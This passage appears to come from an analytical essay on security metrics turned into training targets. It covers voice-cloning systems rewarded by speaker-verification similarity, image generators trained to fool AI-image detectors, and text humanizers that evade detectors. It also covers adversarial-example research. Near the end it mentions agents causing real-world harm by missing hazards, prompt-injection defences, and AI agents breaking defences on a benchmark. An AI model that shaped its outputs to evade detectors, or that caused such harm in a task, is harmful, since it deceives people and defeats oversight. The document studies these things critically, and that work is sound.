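WER is the word error rate as a fraction. A clone with 4% of its words wrong and a SIM of 0.68 scores 0.98 for accuracy and 0.80 for similarity, which gives a total reward of 0.926. Near those values, raising SIM by 0.01 adds about 0.0035 to the reward, almost exactly as much as getting one more word right in every hundred. Above a SIM of 0.85, greater similarity does not increase the reward.

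The training method then compares clones of the same voice reading the same sentence. It subtracts the group's average reward from each clone's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes clones with above-average rewards more likely. The verification model stays fixed throughout, like the detector in the 2018 voice conversion contest.

These five systems are the most direct evidence that a security tool's score steered the work, because their developers built the score into the training. The effect on the score was often small. Inworld's developers raised SIM by training one version of TTS-1 on SIM alone. But in Audio8-TTS, the training stage that rewarded only word accuracy and SIM raised average SIM from 0.639 to 0.643 across nine languages, and in thirteen others it fell from 0.638 to 0.637. JoyAI-Voice 2.0 had the lowest word error rate in its developers' table but ranked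 seventh in average SIM among the twelve systems with a complete set of scores.

FlexiVoice is closest to a security test. Its users supply a voice and an instruction such as "happy", and the developers wanted the emotion to change while the speaker stayed the same. During training, a verification model called CAM++ compared each output with the original voice and returned 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. A clone that passes gets no further reward for sounding more like the original, whereas SIM would go on rewarding small improvements. If every clone in a group gets a 1, none scores above the average, and the verification decision no longer affects the update.

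The developers also reported the share of clones that CAM++ accepted, in a column where higher is better. In a bank's security review, the same number would be a false acceptance rate. During this training, the share accepted fell from 99.2% to 91.0% in an English test with a neutral reference recording, while the share with the requested emotion rose from 58.8% to 89.4%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues explain that the original model tended to copy the reference speaker's delivery along with the voice, and that making a sad speaker sound happy means changing pitch and energy, which lowers the similarity of the embeddings. The developers gave what customers wanted priority over the verification score.

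### Whether better verification software is a better judge of likeness

The habit of choosing the verification model with the lowest EER rests on the assumption that a model that is good at telling people apart is also good at judging how alike they sound. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested this assumption in September 2026. They combined five model set-ups with seven training objectives and trained each of the 35 combinations three times from different random starting points.

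To measure agreement with people, they used a collection in which 13 listeners had rated pairs of recordings for similarity from 1 to 6, with about two ratings per pair. They kept the 16,905 pairs of recordings from different speakers. For each model, they calculated the rank correlation between its cosine similarities and the listeners' ratings. The correlation is 1 if both put all the pairs in the same order.

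Across the 35 conditions, the correlation between EER and agreement with listeners was +0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If better verification meant better agreement, the correlation would have been strongly negative, because EER falls as verification improves. Four publicly available verification models also had low error rates but poor agreement with listeners.

The training objective mattered far more. One common objective, AAM-Softmax, trains a network to sort recordings by speaker and to keep a clear margin between speakers. Another, Angular Prototypical, trains it to place each recording closer to the average of that speaker's other recordings than to any other speaker's average. In one set-up, switching from AAM-Softmax to Angular Prototypical raised agreement with listeners from 0.111 to 0.406, while the EER stayed at 1.47%. A bank comparing error rates would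 have no reason to prefer either model, but a developer using them to grade clones could get quite different rankings.

Chen, Dong and colleagues traced the difference to how many independent directions a model uses to separate voices. They measured this as the effective dimensionality:

*d*eff = (*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ + … )² / (*λ*₁² + *λ*₂² + … )

Each *λ* is the amount of variation between speakers along one direction. *d*eff is 10 if voices vary equally along ten directions, and 1 if they vary along only one. Across the 35 conditions, the correlation between *d*eff and agreement with listeners was −0.95, so models that used fewer directions matched listeners' judgements more closely. People seem to judge voices by a few broad qualities, while a verification model can use many finer cues, including some that listeners ignore.

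The researchers then restricted the embeddings to see whether this would improve agreement with listeners. Cutting one model's embedding from 192 numbers to three raised its agreement from 0.080 to 0.738. It also raised the model's EER from 1.62% to 20.48%, which is about as bad as people are at the same task. A model like that would be useless for securing a bank account but fairly good at judging whether two voices sound alike. Developers who want to measure similarity therefore do not have to use a model that can reliably verify a speaker's identity.

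In the 2020 voice conversion contest, the verification software's EER had a correlation of about 0.9 with listeners' ratings of similarity. That figure isn't comparable with the +0.07, which measures whether models with lower error rates agree better with people. The nearest equivalent to the contest's result is each model's agreement with listeners, which ranged from 0.080 to 0.499 before the researchers shortened any embeddings.

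That gap may exist because the contest compared whole systems, some of which copied the target almost perfectly while others hardly changed the original speaker. Verification software and listeners can both detect a difference that large, and averaging over many recordings removes much of the noise. Chen, Dong and colleagues studied degrees of similarity between different speakers, with only about two ratings for each pair. They also calculated that if they put the same-speaker pairs back in, a trivial rule that scores 1 for the same person and 0 for different people would reach a correlation of 0.715, even though it ignores degrees of similarity.

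SIM is therefore probably reliable for detecting a clone that has lost the speaker's identity, but much less reliable for choosing between systems that score 77.1 and 77.2. However, the 2026 experiment used natural recordings of different people. A similar test on good clones of one person would provide better evidence.

### What SIM leaves out

A clone can have the right timbre and still sound like a machine reading aloud. Cai and colleagues point out that SIM reduces a recording to a compact description of the speaker, which captures little of the delivery, rhythm or timing. Their blind comparisons support this, as listeners rated Audio8-TTS about the same before and after the training stage that rewarded word accuracy and SIM.

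The team added another stage that rewarded realism. Listeners first ranked six open-source systems that had cloned the same voices reading the same sentences. Using four of those systems, the team trained a scoring network to reproduce the ranking, with real human recordings at the top. They had rejected a simple classifier of human and synthetic speech because it could learn to recognise a particular generator instead of judging quality.

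The researchers had taught the scoring network about rhythm by gradually shortening the pauses in recordings and giving the results lower scores. This meant a system could exploit the new reward too, by producing longer speech, so they penalised clones more than 35% longer than the human version. Listeners then rated the final system substantially higher than both earlier versions. Average SIM also rose, from 0.643 to 0.661 in the nine main languages and from 0.637 to 0.679 in the other thirteen. SIM was still part of the reward, so the realism score may not account for all of the improvement, but most of the gain in similarity came after the developers stopped relying on SIM and word accuracy alone.

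*The State of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring realism by the Human Fooling Rate, the share of machine-made recordings that listeners take for human. Systems that had appeared to match human speech in side-by-side comparisons often failed this test. Commercial systems came closer to passing it than open-source ones.

The Human Fooling Rate has advantages over SIM as a measure of quality. It reflects rhythm and everything else a listener can hear, and it exposes inflated claims of human-level speech. But it also measures progress by how often people are deceived. When a fraudster telephones someone, the victim's own hearing is the defence, and the Human Fooling Rate measures how often that defence fails. It may understate the danger, since participants in an experiment know that some of the voices are fake. However, it does not measure whether a voice matches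 a particular person's, so a system could score well with a pleasant voice that belongs to nobody.

### The benefits and the evidence of harm

People who have lost their voices have the strongest reason to want a high similarity score. A speech device that reads their words in a stranger's voice is useful, but one that preserves their own voice also gives back something personal, and developers can use SIM to detect when the voice has drifted. A dubbing studio that wants an actor to sound like herself in another language needs the same check.

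Automatic measures such as SIM also make large evaluations practical. *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open-source cloning systems on a benchmark of 14,370 items, covering accents, background noise, long texts and telephone compression. No listening panel could realistically rate all of that for every new system. The paper lists SIM as one of five measures of generation quality. One useful practical finding from SIM was that similarity rose quickly as the reference recording lengthened to roughly 8 to 12 seconds, then levelled off.

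The best-known evidence against voice login comes from journalists. In February 2023 Joseph Cox of *Vice* used a clone from a commercial service to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. The following month Nick Evershed of *Guardian Australia* got into his own account with Centrelink, the Australian welfare service, using his customer number and a clone made from four minutes of audio. Both reporters knew the other details that the systems asked for. These two cases show that voice login was vulnerable before the five systems above had trained on a verification score, but not how often such attacks succeed or how well the same services would resist them in late 2026.

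Impersonation fraud can succeed without fooling any verification software. The 2019 theft from a British energy company succeeded because an employee believed he was talking to his boss. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were sending AI-generated voice messages that impersonated senior American officials. Better clones help with this kind of fraud, but neither case shows which system the criminals used or what its SIM was. The listening results for Audio8-TTS suggest that a small gain in SIM may make little difference to whether a person is fooled, while more natural rhythm might make a large difference.

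*RVCBench* treats some protections against voice cloning as problems for cloning systems to overcome. Some people add faint noise to their recordings before publishing them, so that cloning systems will copy the voice badly. Jin and colleagues tested several of these protections and measured SIM afterwards. A low score is good for the speaker, and they discuss it as a measure of protection. But they also place the test under robustness, describe systems that the noise defeats as lacking resilience, and recommend that future cloning systems treat robustness, including to such noise, as a main design goal. A developer who followed that advice would build a system that copies the voices of people who have tried to prevent it. In most cases, the protection still reduced the quality of the clones after the researchers tried to remove the noise.

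### Whether a higher SIM opens more accounts

Nobody appears to have shown that the SIM gains in these papers raise acceptance by deployed voice logins. Very large gains would probably have some effect, since both numbers come from comparing embeddings, and verification software already accepted nearly all the recordings from many systems in the 2020 contest. But a gain of one or two hundredths might not carry over, for several reasons.

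A bank's verification model may use different cues from the model that graded the clone, especially if the developer trained against the grading model. The outcome also depends on the bank's threshold, as the example of systems P and Q showed. SIM usually compares a clone with the same recording that the system copied, so a clone may score well partly by reproducing the sound of the microphone or the room. The bank instead compares the clone with a separate recording from the customer's enrolment, and a telephone line may distort the clone.

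The bank may also run a spoofing detector, and SIM is a poor predictor of whether a clone will get past it. Jin and colleagues tested clones from their 18 systems against nine detectors. The median EER was 12.33% for F5-TTS and 36.33% for Spark-TTS, which means Spark-TTS clones were much harder to detect. Yet F5-TTS copied voices more closely, with a SIM of 0.670 on the English sentences of the Seed-TTS test, against 0.584 for Spark-TTS. The comparison is rough because the SIM scores and the detector results come from different recordings.

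## Image and text generators scored by AI detectors

Pictures from image generators often have a recognisable look, with overly smooth skin and an oily sheen on faces. Developers who want to remove it need an easy way to measure realism, as developers of synthetic speech do, and some use software that detects AI-made images. *RealGen* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a generator by rewarding it for pictures that two such detectors scored as likely to be real.

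The usual reward is a human preference score from a model that predicts which images people will like. Ye and colleagues objected that these scores have odd biases, with one model scoring red images higher and another purple ones. More importantly, people don't always prefer realistic images. A candid snapshot may look completely real and still score badly because it is unattractive, so a generator trained to maximise the score drifts towards art and anime. The developers of FLUX-Krea, a rival system, had instead selected good training images by hand, which is expensive and builds in the selectors' taste. Ye and colleagues wanted a measure that needed no people.

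### How the detectors' scores enter the reward

RealGen has two parts. A language model expands the user's short request into a detailed description, and a modified version of FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, makes the picture. The developers trained the language model and then the image generator, using the same three scores for both.

The first score comes from Forensic-Chat, a language model that accepts images and looks for faults a person could see, such as greasy skin, malformed hands or an unnatural blur in the background. The reward is the probability it gives to the answer "real" rather than "fake":

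*r*₁ = exp(*L*real) / (exp(*L*real) + exp(*L*fake))

Each *L* is the model's raw score for that answer. The second detector, OmniAID, looks for irregular noise and frequency patterns, and its reward is *r*₂ = 1 − *P*(fake). The third score, *r*₃, measures how well the picture matches the request. Without it, a convincing picture of the wrong thing could receive a high reward.

Training compares pictures within a batch, as the training of Audio8-TTS did with clones, but standardises the three scores separately before adding them up:

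advantage = Σ (*r*ₖ − mean of *r*ₖ) / (standard deviation of *r*ₖ), summed over *k* = 1, 2, 3

Suppose OmniAID gives four pictures a 1%, 1%, 1% and 5% chance of being real. It classifies all four as fake, but the fourth picture's score is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so training makes the generator more likely to produce pictures like it. A pass-or-fail reward, like the one for the FlexiVoice speech system, would not have helped because all four pictures failed.

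Customers clearly care about the faults that Forensic-Chat looks for, but much less about those that OmniAID looks for. Ye and colleagues write that their reward penalises "imperceptible synthesis traces" as well as visible ones. Removing imperceptible traces mainly makes a picture harder to identify as synthetic, so this part of the reward is strong evidence that a security metric had become a goal in its own right.

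### RealBench and its results

The same paper introduces RealBench, a benchmark of 1,000 captioned photographs, weighted towards portraits. Generators make pictures from the captions, and RealBench ranks the generators in two ways. In the first, each picture's realism score is the probability that it is real, as estimated by detectors. These are the two detectors used in training, another called Effort, and OpenAI's GPT-5 with instructions to look for common faults. In the second, GPT-5 compares two pictures for the same caption and picks the more realistic one. Each generator is tested in at least 3,000 of these comparisons, some against real photographs.

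| Measure (0 to 100) | FLUX.1-dev | RealGen, original request | RealGen, expanded request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic-Chat, used in training | 40.91 | 70.59 | 80.84 |
| OmniAID, used in training | 21.32 | 37.85 | 47.20 |
| Effort, held out | 14.85 | 31.71 | 38.35 |
| GPT-5 on single pictures, held out | 43.03 | 92.79 | 96.73 |
| Pairings won against photographs | 12.61 | 43.41 | 50.15 |

The developers kept Effort out of the training, and its score still more than doubled. They take this as proof that RealGen learned realism in general rather than just how to exploit two detectors. The result does rule out the narrowest kind of overfitting, but a held-out detector can fail for the same reason as the detectors used in training. In *Where Detectors Fail*, Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) tuned a generator against three different detectors in turn and found that the resulting pictures largely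 overlapped in the features one of the detectors used.

Detectors also respond to features unrelated to realism. *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) tested them while separating a picture's file format from its authenticity. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, a version of OmniAID averaged 89.0 over 16 pairings but scored only 70.3 on the worst.

The detector scores in RealBench are average probabilities, so a score of 38.35 from Effort means that it rated the pictures more likely fake than real on average, not that 38% of them passed. The results table has no row for the real photographs, so it is hard to know what a perfect score would be.

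GPT-5's reliability as a judge is also uncertain. It gave images from another generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, an average score of 76.46 when it rated them individually, but preferred them to photographs in only 23.82% of pairs. It preferred RealGen's images in 50.15% of pairs, about the rate expected from chance, which shows that GPT-5 could not reliably pick out the photograph. People might do better or worse. Ye and colleagues put their human evaluations in a supplement and based their main claims on automated ones.

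People may not do much better. In Pavão (2025), *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, 165 people tried to tell photographs from deliberately difficult Midjourney pictures and were right 54% of the time. If human judgement is that weak, newspapers and courts have more reason to rely on detectors, and training a generator against detectors does more damage. The main text of *RealGen* does not discuss misuse, and its developers released their code.

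Five of OmniAID's seven authors worked on RealGen, as did Effort's first author, so some of the researchers who counted the detectors' errors as progress had also built those detectors.

### Whether the reward made detectors fail

Unlike the voice conversion contests, RealGen included a comparison group. It trained three versions of FLUX.1-dev, two with different human preference scores and one with the detector reward, and tested all three without expanding the requests.

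| Reward used in training | Effort | Pairings won against photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None (FLUX.1-dev) | 14.85 | 12.61 |
| PickScore, a preference score | 12.75 | 22.96 |
| HPSv2.1, a preference score | 11.46 | 19.12 |
| Detector reward | 31.71 | 43.41 |

Training on preferences made the pictures look more realistic to GPT-5 but slightly easier for the Effort detector to recognise as fakes. Only training with the detector reward made Effort do worse, so its failure in this experiment was not a by-product of training on people's preferences.

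Evading detectors can also be a by-product. Cao and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a popular variant trained further on high-quality images to make it more photorealistic. Most detectors did much worse on the variant's images, even though both models were given the same prompts and settings. Better training data had produced the kind of detector failure that RealGen's developers sought through the reward.

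Realism and detectability are only loosely related across generators. GPT-Image-1 had the lowest Effort score in the RealBench table, 5.70, but won 33.71% of its pairings with photographs, while FLUX Pro scored 20.94 and won only 18.20%. *MiraGe* (2025) reports that its detector was less accurate on generators with higher quality scores, but it compared only three generators, and its quality score mainly measures how well a picture matches the request. For video, *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) found the same pattern within one generator, but the pattern did not generalise. A detector's error rate is therefore a poor way to rank generators by realism, even when nobody has tried to game it.

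### Other detector rewards, and some alternatives

The Chinese company Meituan describes a reward similar to RealGen's in its *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025), alongside rewards for accurate text, fewer distortions and human preference. Meituan had first used a detector for a harmless purpose, to remove AI-made pictures from its training data, because even a few gave the generator's output a plastic or greasy texture. It then used a detector's "adversarial signal" during reinforcement learning. Human raters judged the finished system's pictures more realistic than Qwen-Image's and slightly more realistic than those of Seedream 4.0, a commercial system. Meituan did not separate the detector's contribution from that of the cleaner data and the other rewards, so the ratings can't show that the detector helped. The reward model described in *Z-Image* (2025) also scores pictures on AI-content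 detection, along with following instructions and aesthetics.

Some researchers train the detector and the generator together. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) keeps training its reward model to separate reference pictures from generated ones as the generator improves, much like a GAN's discriminator. The generator therefore learns to fool that reward model rather than a detector people rely on.

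Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had more ambitious aims for joint training. Their system, *UniGenDet*, both makes pictures and detects fakes. After training the detecting half, they froze it and pushed the generator's internal features towards those the detector computed from real photographs. They describe the generator as learning what makes a picture "undetectable". They measured the benefit with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when the statistics of generated and real pictures are more alike, and it fell from 22.9 to 17.5. The detecting half identified 98.0% of pictures correctly on one benchmark. The main experiments do not include a human study or report how often other detectors miss the new generator's pictures, so it is unclear how far harder-to-detect pictures offset the improvement in the detector.

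Other work from 2026 suggests that developers can fix the visible faults without training against a defence. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports part of the case for RealGen, because none of the existing rewards it tested did much to reduce artifacts. But its remedy uses a language model to check whether a picture contains anything unrealistic, not whether a machine made it. *Diagnose-to-Generate* (2026), which cites *RealGen*, marks the location of each defect so that training can target it. A generator could still learn to fool either judge, but neither reward is designed to train it to hide that its pictures are machine-made.

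Developers can also guard against Goodhart's law by checking such rewards with people. For *Z-Reward* (2026), whose reward covers realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility, professional annotators compared pictures without knowing which system had made them. They preferred the newly trained system to the old one by a margin of 41.3 percentage points.

### Whether detectors recover

Builders can also use a detector's failures to train it, and Cao and colleagues give the best evidence of how much this helps. They tuned Stable Diffusion to produce realistic pictures that a detector would accept as real, then retrained the detector on them. Over seven benchmarks, balanced accuracy (the average of a detector's accuracy on real pictures and on fakes) rose from 63.5% to 78.1% for an older type of network and from 87.4% to 93.9% for a stronger one. Two more rounds with the older network added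 only 1.3 and 0.7 points.

Having more pictures explains only part of the improvement. On five of the benchmarks, adding ordinary Stable Diffusion pictures raised the older network's accuracy from 62.9% to 67.5%, while adding pictures tuned to fool the network raised it to 76.0%. A system like RealGen could therefore be valuable to defenders, provided they retrain their detectors on its output and the detectors' users install the new versions.

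Nobody appears to have published that test for RealGen's own pictures, and the nearest results are mixed. Retraining raised the stronger detector's accuracy from 49.3% to only 66.8% on pictures from a FLUX generator, the family RealGen is built on. *SSAFE* (2026) is more encouraging. Its detector, trained on just 10,000 carefully chosen pictures, caught 94.2% of GPT-Image-1's pictures and correctly passed 98.3% of real photographs. In *REALIS* (2026), retraining raised one detector's score on a difficult test set from 47.9 to 86.9, again on a scale where 50 is chance. The same detector scored only 65.7 on distorted pictures, and another detector barely improved. People often see compressed or resized copies of fakes online, so 65.7 may be closer to the score in ordinary use.

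### Text that passes as human

Software that detects AI-written text has the same two uses. *AuthorMist* (David and Gervais, 2025) describes a system that turns machine text into "human-like writing". Its headline results are attack success rates of 78.6% to 96.2% against individual detectors and an automatic score showing that the meaning changed little. Neither result measures whether a reader would think a person wrote the text.

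Experienced readers can be much harder to fool than detection software. In *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five frequent ChatGPT users to judge 300 articles, some of them altered to avoid detection. The majority vote was wrong about one article. Most of the detectors in the study did worse, so a text can pass a detector and still seem obviously artificial to an experienced reader.

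Detectors and readers sometimes agree. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI systems' and trained writers' imitations of 50 award-winning authors. When the AI systems had only instructions and examples, detectors flagged 97% of their passages, and expert readers strongly preferred the human versions. When the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's books, detectors flagged 3%, and the experts preferred the AI versions for both style and quality. The researchers were studying harm to authors' livelihoods, and they used the detection rate to help explain the readers' choices. They based their claim about quality on the readers' judgments, which is sounder than relying on the detector alone.

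### False accusations

David and Gervais defend their work by arguing that detectors threaten innocent writers, and there is good evidence for this. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased against Non-Native English Writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors labelled about 61% of the essays as AI-generated, although they made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. In OpenAI's tests, its detector caught only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. OpenAI withdrew it in July 2023, six months after its release.

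Research on false accusations measures how often a detector flags human writing, while a pass rate measures how often it misses machine writing. Liang and colleagues needed only human essays to show the bias, and did not have to build anything that evades a detector. But the pass rate also matters to someone who has been accused. Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which a machine wrote 100, with a detector that wrongly flags 2% of human work:

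| Machine-written essays caught | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accused who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 18 | 18% |
| 10% | 10 | 18 | 64% |

If most machine-written essays pass the detector, a flag is weak evidence of cheating. Publishing the pass rate can therefore protect students, because it may persuade a university to stop treating a flag as proof. Releasing a system that raises the pass rate, however, still leaves the same 18 students facing an accusation, and the university may make the detector stricter, which would increase that number.

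Vanderbilt University switched off the AI detector made by Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, in August 2023. Turnitin had stated a false positive rate of 1%, and Vanderbilt calculated that, at that rate, about 750 of the 75,000 papers it had submitted the year before could have been wrongly flagged. This calculation did not depend on how often the detector missed machine-written papers.

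## Adversarial examples and the count of attack papers

Research on adversarial examples treats a model's failure as the result itself, whereas developers who train image or speech generators against a detector usually hope that its failures show realism. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often slightly, so that a model misclassifies it. The field grew out of the discovery that image classifiers could give a wrong answer after a change that people typically could not see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that this discovery had no security motive at first. Many later papers gave a security motive, and measured both attacks and defences by how often a model misclassified altered images.

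### The standard task

The researcher starts with a set of labelled test images. For each image *x* with correct label *y*, a program looks for the change *δ* that makes the model's answer as wrong as possible without exceeding a fixed limit, *ε*:

maximise over *δ*: *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

*L* is the loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse, and ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change. Papers often measure it as the largest change to any single value in the image. The researcher then reports the share of altered images that the model misclassifies, or the share it still classifies correctly.

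Suppose an image consists of a row of four grey pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, and the limit is 8:

| Version of the image | Pixel values | Largest change | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 180, 60, 220 | – | – |
| Faint noise | 108, 172, 68, 212 | 8 | Yes |
| Slightly brighter | 110, 190, 70, 230 | 10 | No |
| Moved one pixel to the right | 100, 100, 180, 60 | 160 | No |

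The limit made scoring automatic because a change of 8 levels should not alter what a picture shows. The altered image keeps its original label, and nobody has to check it. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, helped devise this test. He and his colleagues intended it as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped a solution would carry over to harder problems.

The limit also made papers comparable. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, give typical results for a classifier of small photographs, with a limit of 8 out of 255. They trained two versions, one normally and one by adversarial training, in which the model learns to classify altered images correctly.

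| Accuracy | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 93.07% | 82.60% |
| Attack with full access to the model | 2.25% | 51.59% |
| Attack that sees only the model's outputs | 42.67% | 81.32% |

Another laboratory can test a new defence on the same photographs, with the same limit on pixel changes, and see whether it beats 51.59%. Without an agreed limit the comparison would mean little, because an attacker who could change every pixel by any amount could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog.

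### What the limit leaves out

Gilmer and colleagues found these rules, or close variants, in well over fifty papers on defences. They then looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make a change that nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past copyright software, but viewers will put up with a cropped picture or a large border. A spammer can draw an image from scratch. Papers often described an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car, but knocking the sign over is easier and works on every model.

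The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a photograph by one pixel exceeds the limit (see the table of pixel values), but hardly anyone would see the difference.

A defence designed for the limit can make a system easier to attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model makes a mistake. In Eykholt and colleagues' results, the adversarially trained model misclassified 17.4% of unaltered photographs, compared with 6.9% for the normal model, so this attack would succeed about two and a half times as often against the adversarially trained model.

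Whether the protection is worth that price depends on how common attacks are. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, offer a simple break-even rule for cases where all errors cost the same:

*p* × *A* = *z*

Here *p* is the share of inputs that come from attackers, *A* is the normal model's accuracy, and *z* is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. With the figures from Eykholt and colleagues, attacks would have to make up more than 11% of all inputs for the robust model to be more accurate overall. This overstates the robust model's benefit because it assumes that the model does as well on attacks as on ordinary inputs. Using its measured accuracy under the full-access attack raises the break-even point to about 17%. Few companies would expect that many attacks, but a successful attack may do far more harm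 than an ordinary mistake, and the robust model is then worth using at much lower attack rates.

In the paper itself, Goodfellow disagreed with part of the critique. He argued that counting errors on ordinary inputs misses what makes some errors dangerous, such as being easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. In his view, researchers should weight accuracy on ordinary and adversarial inputs according to the conditions a system will face.

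A defence for a handwritten-digit classifier had withstood every attack within its limit. When Gilmer and colleagues altered only the background, by as much as they liked, and left the digits readable, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. They observed that the best defences essentially optimised the metric directly, and that the gains did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. Defenders in this field had made a security metric their training target, and so worked on protection against an attacker who may not exist.

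### How real attackers behave

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The gradients in the title are calculations that many academic attacks use to find the most damaging change. In July 2022, a commercial detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of them, stopping when they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. The most common tactics, none of which requires gradients, were altering the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20).

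The researchers admitted that they could not be certain how the attackers had made any given page. Their sample also contained only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. If a very good adversarial example had led the detector to classify a page as genuine, nobody would have reviewed it.

Apruzzese and colleagues also describe how Facebook fights spam. Its software first checks for automated activity, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual behaviour. The classifier that examines a picture or text comes last, and it is what most academic attacks target. An attacker who sends thousands of slightly different pictures to probe that classifier would probably set off an earlier defence.

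Eykholt and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea by adding a software monitor to detect runs of similar queries. The full-access attack eventually beat the adversarially trained model in all 100 trials without the monitor, but in only 7 with it. An attacker who correctly guessed the monitor's settings could still succeed nearly every time, but only by sending many more queries. Defenders get no credit on the standard task for forcing attackers to send those extra queries.

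A 2021 contest analysed by Apruzzese and colleagues is a small example of how a scoring rule can change an attacker's methods. Entrants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by successful evasions and by how few queries they sent. Four teams evaded every detector with every page, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners had planned a method that needed many queries, but switched to one that relied on expertise when they noticed that the leading team had sent only a few hundred. Their method took two people 42 days, whereas the person who came third finished in 12. Most criminals would surely prefer the quicker method.

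Later studies have mostly supported the finding that attackers use simple methods. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) examined large collections of real pages and found relatively simple strategies. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's security testers report that rudimentary methods can trick many vision models. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) found that evasive pages were easier for people to recognise. Participants identified 63% of the evasive pages collected from the web as phishing, compared with 51% of ordinary phishing pages.

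Academic attacks are still relevant, however. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry. Outsiders could both inspect the model and submit inputs in only 4.1% of cases, but they had the access needed for attacks that don't require the model's internals in 34.6%. Most of the attacks they compared needed 100 to 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents reported a cap in that range, but another 15.5% allowed unlimited queries, so such attacks would be feasible there too. Grosse and colleagues concluded that research often makes assumptions that are too generous to attackers, but that all six kinds of attack they studied could occur in practice.

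The mismatch has reappeared with AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected reports of agents causing harm. Of 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database that was also the live one. Defences against prompt injection cannot help there because they look for instructions that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads. Counts of reported incidents can miss attacks that nobody noticed. But when the researchers rebuilt incidents and ran five current models on them, every model caused more harm in the incidents without an attacker than in the prompt injections.

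### Why a high attack score was often the honest one

An unrealistic test can still expose a false claim. A defence paper that promises security within a limit is making a claim about every possible change within it, but researchers can try only some of them. Their results therefore give an upper bound:

accuracy against the worst allowed change ≤ accuracy against any attack the researcher tries

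Suppose a weak attack fools a model on 20 of 100 images, so the defence appears to be 80% accurate. If a stronger attack within the same limit fools it on 90, its true accuracy is at most 10%. The higher attack success rate gives a better estimate of security, and a researcher who stopped at the weak attack would have misled readers.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defences presented that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their developers had claimed that they protected against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven depended on disrupting the calculations that attack programs use to find damaging changes to an input. Those changes still existed, but the usual programs could not find them.

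Athalye and colleagues kept to each paper's own limit and used stronger attacks. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven, although three of these were tested without the adversarial training that the original papers had combined with the defence. The seventh kept 55%. The other two defences used forms of adversarial training, and their original claims held up. One kept 47% accuracy, and the other kept 15% at about half the usual limit. The datasets and limits varied, so these percentages can't be used to rank the defences, but most of the nine offered far less protection than their papers had claimed.

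Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that this study and two related ones had found weaker than reported. The high attack scores helped anyone who might have installed one of those defences. The scores tested public claims about security, and testing such a claim is a much better reason to report a defence's failure than showing that a picture looks real.

Goodhart's law soon applied to the remedy too. Athalye and colleagues had listed warning signs that a defence was only disrupting the calculations, and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reported in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that developers of new defences began to treat the absence of those signs as proof of robustness. The researchers found that a defence could pass the checklist and still appear strong because it disrupted the calculations.

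Breaking defences has since become a test of AI systems too. In March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* reported that an AI agent had broken 18 of 24 defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 taken from real research code. AI agents have improved greatly since then. Higher scores might mean faster checks of new defences, but the benchmark is also a direct capability target.

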